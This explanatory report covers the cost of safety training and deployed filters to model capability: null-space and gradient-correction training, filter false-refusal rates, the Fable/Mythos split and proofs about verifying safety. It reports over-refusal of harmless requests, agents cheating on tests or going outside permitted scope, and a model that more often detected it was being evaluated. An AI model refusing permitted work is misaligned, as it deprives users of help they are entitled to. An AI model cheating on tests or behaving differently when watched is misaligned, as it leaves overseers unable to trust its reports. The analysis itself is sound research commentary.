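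Another approach is to keep the safety examples as they are and restrict what the training may change. Niu, Xiao and colleagues do this in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), using the same geometry that Ronchetti used for unlearning. They run 1,000 questions on common sense, mathematics and programming through the model and record the inputs to each layer. During safety training, they remove the part of every gradient that would act along the directions these inputs mainly use. The remaining directions form the null space, and changes along them should leave the model's answers to the recorded questions unchanged. For example, if general questions activated only the first of a layer's two inputs, safety training could change the weights on the second by any amount without changing the layer's output on those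 questions.

The table compares this method with ordinary preference training on safety labels. "Harmful answers" is the share of HarmBench requests for which a model gave harmful help.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | Ordinary safety training | Null-space training | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Null-space training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 63.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
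| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 62.6% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 27.6% | 22.9% | 27.1% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Null-space training made both models safer and changed nearly every other score by at most one point. The exception was Llama's instruction-following score, which fell by about 3 points, slightly more than it did under ordinary safety training. Both models had already received safety training from their developers and refused most harmful requests at the start, so making them safer was easier than making s1.1-32B safe.

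The mathematical guarantee applies only to the recorded inputs, and it is only approximate because real inputs use every direction at least a little. A developer can protect more skills by recording more questions, but this leaves fewer directions free for safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 questions, the models kept more of their general ability but were less safe.

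*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction at each step of reinforcement learning. It calculates one gradient for safety and another for reasoning. If the two agree, it leaves the safety gradient alone. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that points against reasoning. For example, suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). The −0.6 would undo some reasoning, so the method replaces it with 0. The resulting safety gradient, (0, 0.8), keeps 80% of its original length.

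Training also includes mathematics, programming and general questions throughout. For safety, the model receives separate rewards for assessing the request in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice along with a refusal. Sun and colleagues applied the method to three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Parameters | General average, before | General average, after | Safety average, before | Safety average, after |
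|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94% | 47.39% | 30.98% | 82.66% |
| 7 billion | 65.50% | 64.82% | 44.03% | 92.80% |
| 14 billion | 73.35% | 73.84% | 65.80% | 94.28% |

These results are much better than those Huang and colleagues obtained, but some losses don't show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on MMLU, and its average rose only because it solved one more AIME problem. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score on a test of safe reasoning rose from 47.1 to 78.4, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

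Sun and colleagues write that the correction effectively eliminates the safety tax. They prove that a corrected step cannot make the model worse at the reasoning examples used to calculate it, if the step is small enough. Steps in actual training may be too large for this to hold, and the examples do not cover every skill. The correction also accounts for only part of the benefit. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, about a point lower than with it. Without the general practice questions, the model scored 30.1%.

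The 7-billion-parameter version with the scores in the table also refused 48% of harmless requests on over-refusal tests, up from 5% for the original model. Additional training on harmless examples reduced this to 22%.

### Is some of the loss unavoidable?

Better methods have removed most of the loss, but a perfect method might still have to give up something. Young's theory, in which an angle α separates safety from capability and training can push the model a distance B, offers a way to estimate how much. For any change in capability C, the largest possible gain in safety is:

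S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Suppose α is 100°, so the two directions conflict slightly. A full push towards safety gives S = B and changes capability by B cos 100°, a loss of about 0.17B. If the developer allows no loss, C is zero and the formula gives S = B sin 100°, or about 0.985B. Giving up 1.5% of the safety gain therefore avoids the entire loss of capability. The developer could also require a capability gain of 0.17B and still get 94% of the safety gain.

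The trade-off is so favourable because a small change of direction reduces progress only slightly. A walker who veers 10° from due north still covers 98.5% of the northward distance and also moves well to the side. The trade-off gets worse as the conflict grows.

| Angle | Capability change from a full push towards safety | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
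| 0° | +B | 0 | 1 |
| 80° | +0.17B | 0.985B | 0.03 |
| 100° | −0.17B | 0.985B | 0.03 |
| 150° | −0.87B | 0.50B | 0.75 |
| 180° | −B | 0 | 1 |

Young's tax rate leaves out the sign of the overlap, so it is the same at 80°, where safety training improves capability, as at 100°, where safety training reduces it. Young proposes using the rate to predict, before training begins, which skills will get worse. A developer who does this should keep the sign, because otherwise the forecast will also include skills that training would improve.

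General capability consists of many skills, and protecting all of them is harder than protecting one. In Young's theory, if the skills are unrelated to one another, their tax rates add up, and the safety available without loss is B times the square root of one minus the total. With 20 skills, each at 100° to safety, the total is about 0.6 and the developer can obtain only 63% of the full safety gain. This may be why Niu and colleagues' models became less safe as the researchers protected more questions.

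The formula describes the best possible training, and real training can do much worse. For example, averaging the weights from before and after training scales back the whole change. At 100°, an equal average halves both the safety gain and the loss, leaving 0.5B of safety and a loss of 0.09B, while the best possible training would give 0.985B of safety with no loss. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to safety, such as by shortening its thinking. Huang and colleagues' 31-point loss is therefore weak evidence about the angle between safety and reasoning.

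Young takes that result as evidence that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, but Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning. Young also suggests that the remaining losses under null-space training were in mathematics and coding, but the largest loss was in following instructions.

Measuring whether the tax shrinks as models grow would give better evidence. Young predicts, but has not tested, that crowding inside the model contributes about m/d to the tax rate. Here m is the number of skills unrelated to safety, and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent text. With 100 such skills, this part of the rate would fall from 0.024 at a width of 4,096 to 0.012 at 8,192. The tax on arithmetic and translation should follow this pattern. For chemistry and persuasive writing, Young expects the tax to level off above zero, because dangerous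 and harmless uses draw on the same knowledge.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 67% on school maths and 87% on MATH500, and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 38% and 20%. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, the smaller model lost 95% of its margin above chance and the larger one lost 70%. The larger model kept more of its ability on all three tests, as expected under the crowding theory. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a larger model may just be better at distinguishing when to refuse from when to think.

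The theory also assumes that safety and capability correspond to straight directions that stay fixed during training. Young expects this assumption to hold only for small changes and for average requests. Training a model to resist determined attackers would probably reduce its capability more.

### When the same training makes a model more useful

The strongest evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from tests of what people want from a model. Human raters preferred Ouyang and colleagues' tuned 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On a test of common misconceptions, the tuned models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When a task required them to use only the text supplied, they made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The tuning used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

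The skills that got worse also mattered less to OpenAI's customers than the benchmarks implied. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model that loses a few points on a reading test but gets much better at writing what people ask for is more useful to most customers, though it can be less useful to someone who needs a translation.

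Those gains came mainly from learning to follow instructions. The evidence that refusal training itself improves performance is much weaker. Xie and colleagues' best model gained 1.4 points on reasoning, and Niu and colleagues' version of Qwen gained about a point on olympiad mathematics. Differences this small could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues' smallest model gained 1.5 points, but it was trained on mathematics and programming as well as safety, so the mathematics and programming may explain the gain. A fairer comparison would be with a model given the same training without the safety examples.

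The remaining losses rarely affect the same skill in every model. SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's programming score on LiveCodeBench but slightly raised the scores of the smaller and larger models. Null-space training made Llama worse at following instructions, but not Qwen. If refusing harmful requests inherently harmed these skills, the losses should be more consistent across models, so they are more likely to be accidents of training.

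MMLU is a possible exception, since scores fell in three of the four models that Sun and colleagues trained. The test includes questions on virology, computer security and other sensitive subjects, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Scores for each subject would help show whether the models had lost knowledge or were refusing questions that looked dangerous.

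## Filters and refusals in deployed systems

Unlike refusal training, a filter does not change a model's weights. It separately checks the finished model's inputs and outputs, so it can block an answer without making the model less capable. Anthropic already removes its filters for some customers. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), users with a legitimate business need can apply for access without them. Filters also block some harmless requests and require extra computing.

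### How a filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with weapons. The researchers started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for both kinds of subject, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them.

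The input classifier checks a request before the model answers. The output classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. As with a data filter, a lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

### What the first filters cost

A strict prototype filter, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed for each answer by 23.7%, so a company with a fixed number of chips could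 serve about a fifth fewer requests.

Chemists would notice the filter much more than other users would. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals it caused in general traffic. The filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. If a model could answer 60% of the GPQA chemistry questions and the filter blocked 26% of the questions at random, the model's score would fall to about 44%, even though its chemistry ability had not changed.

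Broader filters also make more mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a different list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. They found that larger classifiers usually made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions while catching the same share of harmful requests. A developer can therefore reduce false refusals by paying for the computing that a larger classifier needs.

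### Cheaper successors

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a filter that needs far less computing. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. They estimate that a probe for a typical model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

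The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses some computing but does not block the answer. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording its decisions on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

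The new system needed 3.5% as much computing as their version of the older filter. If the older one added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%.

Most of the fall in false refusals must have come from changes other than the new design, such as better training data or different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older filter refused only 0.073% of traffic. Two other designs in the same paper, which needed more compute, refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

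### Harmless requests that current models refuse

Models refuse some harmless requests even without a filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports tests with sensitive but acceptable requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, including violence and child safety. Fable 5 is available to the public, and Mythos 5 only to vetted users.

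| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% |

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company places before each conversation. With Anthropic's Claude.ai prompt, Fable's refusals rose from about one request in 10,000 to one in 200. The rise may be partly due to an instruction Anthropic had added to decline specific guidance on doses and combinations of illegal drugs. A developer can undo such a change by editing a few sentences.

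Mythos 5 refused far fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It responded safely to 97.1% of harmful requests, compared with 97.5% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that a more capable model can be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although Anthropic's refusal training may also have improved between the models.

These figures leave out an important drawback for Fable users, who sometimes get replies from a weaker model. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable, the system usually passes it to an Opus model. If Opus answers, the test presumably counts the request as answered.

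### A small error rate over a long task

An agent writing software or researching a subject may take hundreds of steps, and a filter can interrupt any of them. If each step independently has a probability p of a false refusal, the probability of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this probability for the rates from the two papers on constitutional classifiers.

| False refusals per step | Chance of interruption in 100 steps | In 500 steps | In 1,000 steps |
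|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.38% | 32% | 85% | 98% |

Developers measured these rates on ordinary traffic, which is mostly shorter exchanges, so the rates for agents may differ. False refusals also cluster by subject. Suppose the average is 0.05% per step, but all the false refusals happen in the 1% of tasks that involve chemistry. Those tasks would have a 5% chance of interruption at every step and would almost never reach step 500. The other 99% would run without interruption, so a few users would find the agent useless even though most noticed no problem.

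Agents are also more exposed to the filters because they read so much. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's words. An agent could trigger one by opening a file that its user has never read. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user doesn't notice a false alarm at step 50 of 500, the weaker model does the remaining 450 steps.

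### One model released under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra filters on Fable. Comparing them is therefore an unusually good way to measure how much filters reduce performance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the same arrangement. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November and presumably share weights too. If so, a low cybersecurity score for Fable 5.2 would reflect its filters, and Mythos 5.2 would be the better guide to what the model can do.

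As of September, Fable's filters covered four kinds of request:

- **Cybersecurity:** building attack tools and other offensive techniques. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent switching even in routine security work.
- **Biology and chemistry:** a large share of dual-use questions, including virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research.
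- **Copying the model:** attempts to extract its reasoning or use its answers to train another model.
- **Building frontier models:** a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips or large training systems.

At launch, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic was sending flagged biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Users lose only the difference in capability between Fable and the replacement model, so a better replacement reduces the loss even if the filter makes just as many mistakes. Software developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a replacement model.

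Anthropic first handled the fourth category differently. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original policy, under which Fable would give less effective help without telling the user, through methods that included rewriting the prompt and altering the model's internal activity. According to the system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card to describe a visible switch to Opus instead.

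The hidden version was an exception to the rule that filters leave a model's ability intact, because it weakened the model while it was working. It would also have made capability harder to measure, since nobody outside the company could tell whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened. Even with visible switching, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

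### What the filters do to scores

The table gives Anthropic's scores for Mythos (the shared model without Fable's filters), Fable (the same model with them), and Opus 4.8. The last column shows how much of Mythos's lead over Opus 4.8 remains with the filters on.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 97% |
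| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |
| Reproducing known security flaws (CyberGym) | 83.8% | close to Opus | 78.1% | almost none |
| Attacking the Firefox browser's code | 88.4% | close to Opus | 8.8% | almost none |

Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable, because the filters triggered so consistently that its results were nearly identical to Opus's. On another test of attack skills, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The model kept all its skill at attacking software, but the public could get only Opus's level of help.

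The filters' effect on biology is less clear because the card gives no biology scores for Fable. According to Anthropic's summary, Fable scores near Opus wherever the filters trigger. On the harder half of BioMysteryBench, a test of biology research, Mythos scored 46.1% and Opus 40%. If every question triggered the filter, the score would drop by about 6 points, much less than in the Firefox test. In practice, a working biologist might lose more through repeated interruptions.

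The command-line test shows how filters can affect ordinary work. Fable switched to Opus in 20.9% of attempts and scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos. If the filters caused the whole difference, they lowered scores on the switched attempts by almost 18 points on average, more than three times Mythos's overall lead over Opus. Mythos's lead may be largest on tasks that resemble security work, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower scores. With 445 attempts per model, chance could also explain much of the gap.

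Switching is less common in ordinary use. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. But that average includes both people who never raise a filtered subject and people who work in one. Rebuilding a program from its compiled form, for example, is legitimate engineering work, but the cybersecurity filters block the core task in a benchmark of it, so Anthropic didn't report Fable's results.

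A model can also become less useful without any change to its weights when a company tightens its filters. Fable returned on July 1, after a government-ordered withdrawal, with additional cybersecurity filters. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users then found it worse at coding and biology, and that Anthropic acknowledged some routine coding tasks would go to Opus. The complaints are weak evidence of how often this happened, but they are what one would expect from a broader filter on an unchanged model.

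Filters can also let the public use more capable models than it otherwise could. Anthropic released Fable, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public less than three months after Mythos Preview's restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, argues that the realistic alternative to a filtered Fable was using Opus all the time. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable scored 29.3% with its filters on, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

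This argument is convincing if Anthropic would have withheld the model, as its treatment of Mythos Preview suggests. It does not justify every false alarm, since a more precise filter would have allowed the same release with fewer interruptions. Anthropic writes that it made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. In November, it instead paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

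### Are better-behaved models more capable?

Comparing models from different companies is much harder than comparing Fable with Mythos. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
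| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three models with the lowest rates come from the companies with the strongest public models, so good conduct and high capability tend to go together here. At the very least, a company can build a leading model that rarely cheats. Conduct can also vary a lot within one company, as it does between the two Google models. The Flash model is from Google's line of smaller, faster models and belongs to an earlier generation.

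Other evidence suggests that more capable models don't always behave better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol belonged to a powerful new family of models, but Forkast reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. Anthropic found Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview but slightly worse in tests of its conduct.

The British government's AI Security Institute studied cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, including alignment training, as well as on raw capability.

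Even a strong correlation between conduct and capability would not show that safety training improves capability. A rich company can hire more people to work on both. Greater capability could also improve conduct, because a model that can solve a problem honestly has less need to cheat. Cheating can also raise the scores that researchers use to measure capability. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in a test to do better on it, so a model trained not to cheat could score lower without being less capable.

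Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model at the top of Gray Swan's list, falsified data much less often than Sol in tests by Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. But it also detected much more often that it was being evaluated, so some of its improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

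A company could test whether training a model not to cheat also makes it more capable. It would give two copies of one base model the same post-training, except that only one copy would be trained not to cheat, and then test both on tasks where cheating earns no credit. If the copy trained not to cheat solved more of the tasks, that training would have improved its capability too.

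## Mathematical proofs of a conflict between safety and generality

The losses measured in experiments are specific to particular models and methods, so a better method might avoid them, but a mathematical proof could show that no method can. Several researchers have published such proofs. The most precise, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good as people at reasoning all at once. The implications for real systems depend on how the paper defines those three terms.

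### The definitions

A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" to any question, so a system that always does so is accurate. Trusting a system here means assuming that it is accurate. People may base this assumption on a proof or on testing, and this assumption may be wrong.

A system reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. If the system uses randomness, any chance above zero of giving the right answer is enough. This standard is demanding in one respect, because a system that can never solve one of these problems fails it, even if it outperforms everyone on a million others.

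### A program that does the opposite

The main task in the proof is to judge whether a computer program will finish or run forever. Suppose an AI system, A, does this and always eventually gives an answer. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, G, that runs A to judge whether G itself will finish. G enters an endless loop if A's output is yes and stops after any other output.

| A's answer about G | What G then does | Is the answer true? |
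|---|---|---|
| It will finish | Runs forever | No |
| It will not finish | Stops | No |
| Don't know | Stops | A has made no claim |

Either definite answer would be false, so an accurate system has to answer "don't know". A person who trusts A never to give a false answer can work out that G will finish, because G runs forever only if A answers that it will finish, and that answer would then be false. A may be able to follow every step of this argument, but giving the conclusion as its answer would make the conclusion false.

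In this simple version, the person could also run G and watch it stop, without trusting A. The full proof uses a program that must finish on infinitely many inputs, so running it cannot show that it always finishes. Each input is a program together with a supposed record of A examining that program. If the record is valid and ends with A declaring that the program always finishes, G runs the program and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise G stops. If A is accurate, every program that G runs will finish, and so will G. This is the person's proof that G always finishes, and it depends on trusting A. But if A ever declared that G always finishes, someone could give G the record of that declaration, and G would call itself forever.

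Alan Turing used the same kind of self-reference in the 1930s to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. Kurt Gödel had already used a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof" to show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued from Gödel's result that human minds can do what no machine can. A common objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan's narrower claim applies only to systems that are both accurate and trusted.

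They also prove versions for planning and for time-limited problems. In one, the program asks A whether the program will stop within T steps, and stops at once if A says no. A cannot truthfully say no until almost T steps have passed. If T is a trillion, A must work for nearly a trillion steps or abstain, while a person who trusts A can prove the answer in a few lines.

### What this costs an ordinary system

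The theorem implies that a perfectly accurate system will do worse than the people who trust it on at least one problem. It does not imply that ordinary safeguards lower performance on useful tasks. G is built around A specifically to make A fail, so this limit would not lower A's score on a chemistry or programming exam. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

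In the simple version, A's caution isn't the reason it fails. If A always gives the same answer to the same question, a reckless system in its place would be wrong about G whatever it claimed, so A loses no correct answer by abstaining. People can fail in the same way. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?", and she has to say yes or no. Either answer is wrong. Bob, who is watching, can easily say what she did, but nobody would conclude from this that Alice is less intelligent than Bob.

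A developer could train a new system to solve G, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that someone could then write another G based on the new system. They add, more speculatively, that a program that calls the system judging it may not be implausible once AI systems have general-purpose abilities. For example, an attacker might write a program that runs a safety scanner on itself and does harm only if the scanner labels it harmless. A perfectly accurate scanner would abstain, so the program would do no harm, and a company that blocks everything its scanner cannot clear would lose one harmless and useless program.

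### Allowing some mistakes

No developer achieves perfect accuracy, so it matters whether the conflict also holds under a weaker requirement. Panigrahy and Sharan examine a version in which A may randomize its answers, outputting "halts" for a given program with probability p. If p is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p.

The conflict remains because their program queries A repeatedly to find out whether p is above or below one half, then does the opposite. If p is 0.8, the program halts at most about 1% of the time, and if p is 0.2, it halts at least 99% of the time. Both results are far outside the permitted range, as is the result when p is exactly one half. A can therefore never answer "halts", even though the program then halts at least 99% of the time.

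This tolerance is wide, but it applies to every program separately, including one designed to defeat A, so it differs from permitting an occasional wrong answer. If a perfectly accurate system instead guesses yes or no at random in one of every million cases where it would have said "don't know", it will make a false claim at most about once in two million questions. But it now has some chance of solving each yes-or-no problem, which is all that the original definition of human-level reasoning requires. This is a loophole, since the system is no cleverer than before, but it means that the theorem does not establish a conflict for systems with a small permitted error rate.

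In other settings, ruling out one kind of error can lead to many more of another kind. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses programs that learn to check steps of reasoning by choosing among a set of possible rules. With 1,024 possible rules, a learner that must never accept a wrong step can make 1,023 mistakes in the worst case, all of them rejections of correct steps. A learner that is allowed to make both kinds of mistake can keep the total to about 10.

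### Hard in the worst case, easier in practice

Turing's result still allows correct judgments about whether most real programs finish. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 tasks from a software-verification competition. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 0.98 on programs that finish and 0.97 on programs that may not.

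To make the models more cautious, the researchers then asked each one ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all its definite answers agreed. F1 counts an "unknown" as a mistake, so it reflects any correct answers lost to this caution.

| Model | Unknown, one attempt | Unknown, ten attempts | F1 on programs that finish, one attempt | F1, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
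| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3% | 8% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| CWM | 6% | 22% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 23% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Caution hurt the stronger models less, because their repeated answers to the same question rarely differed. It also improved every model's score under the competition's own rules, which give 2 points for correctly saying that a program finishes, give none for "unknown", and deduct 32 for wrongly saying that it finishes. Qwen's score rose from 225 to 2,895. So whether abstaining improves a system depends on how much a wrong answer matters to the user.

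Giving a correct answer was also much easier than proving it. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program might never finish, it supplied valid formal evidence only 41% of the time.

### Proofs that safety is hard to verify

A second family of arguments concerns verification. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying an AI system's safety becomes intractable as the system becomes more capable. Yao's central proof uses a system with m yes-or-no inputs that behaves safely when a certain logical formula is true and unsafely when it is false. Verifying the system requires showing that the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of inputs. This problem is coNP-complete. A single counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every formula.

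Yao extends the proof to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the permitted failure rate is below 2^−m, which is less than one failure among all possible inputs. Yao expects society to demand failure rates of one in a billion from powerful systems and places that rate in the intractable range. The proof does not support this, because one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, and a computer could then try all of the possible inputs, which number at most about 540 million. When m is 100, the proof covers only failure rates below about one in 10^30.

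Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion random tests without a failure. That would be expensive, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Yao objects that a capable system with the wrong goals would seek out rare failures, so average performance is not very reassuring. This objection is a good reason to search for failures deliberately, as attackers do, but it does not extend the proof to failure rates outside its scope.

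The proof also assumes that a system could compute any function of its inputs, whereas a developer only has to check one particular system. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk make this point about an earlier impossibility argument. They note that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

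Verifying particular neural networks is an active field with an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how entrants' tools try to prove or refute exact properties within a time limit, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer when the image changes slightly. A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150, so entrants have a strong incentive to build tools that answer "unknown" when uncertain. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

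The difficulty also extends beyond artificial examples. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes an earlier result that randomising a network's parameters does not make verification easy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several such proofs and concludes that they limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment, but do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

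Two of Yao's other claims would matter more for capability if they held. The first is that training for capability generally works against safety, but Yao only sketches a proof. Even where the two conflict, a developer can correct for it, as Niu and colleagues did when they made two models safer with almost no change in most other scores. The second claim is that safe systems occupy no volume in the space of possible network weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof overlooks systems that exceed the required safety margin. If the required margin is 1 and a system has a margin of 1.5, any small enough change to its weights leaves it above 1, so it is surrounded by other safe systems, which together do occupy volume.

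### When "general" means able to rewrite itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) derives a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy" from Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem extends Turing's result, about whether a program finishes, to any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita applies it to whether a system will remain safe after its next self-modification. No algorithm can decide this in general, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

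A "general" system here can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. A released model with fixed weights is therefore narrow, even if it can translate, program and pass medical exams, so the dichotomy does not concern general capability in the usual sense of performance across many tasks. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that exhaustive search could in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though it might take impossibly long, and that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe.

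Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem and propose that developers avoid its limits by assembling a system from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring that the system always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this guarantee would not cover later versions that the system created by modifying itself. That is a serious objection to unrestricted self-modification, which developers can choose not to allow.

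### Unproved safety and lost capability

People learn something about a system when they prove it safe, but neither the proof nor the lack of one changes what the system can do. If a mathematician proved tomorrow that a model never gives harmful advice, the model would write software as well as it does today. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey many impossibility theorems and conclude that the purely logical ones rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also find that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on assumptions that limit their use.

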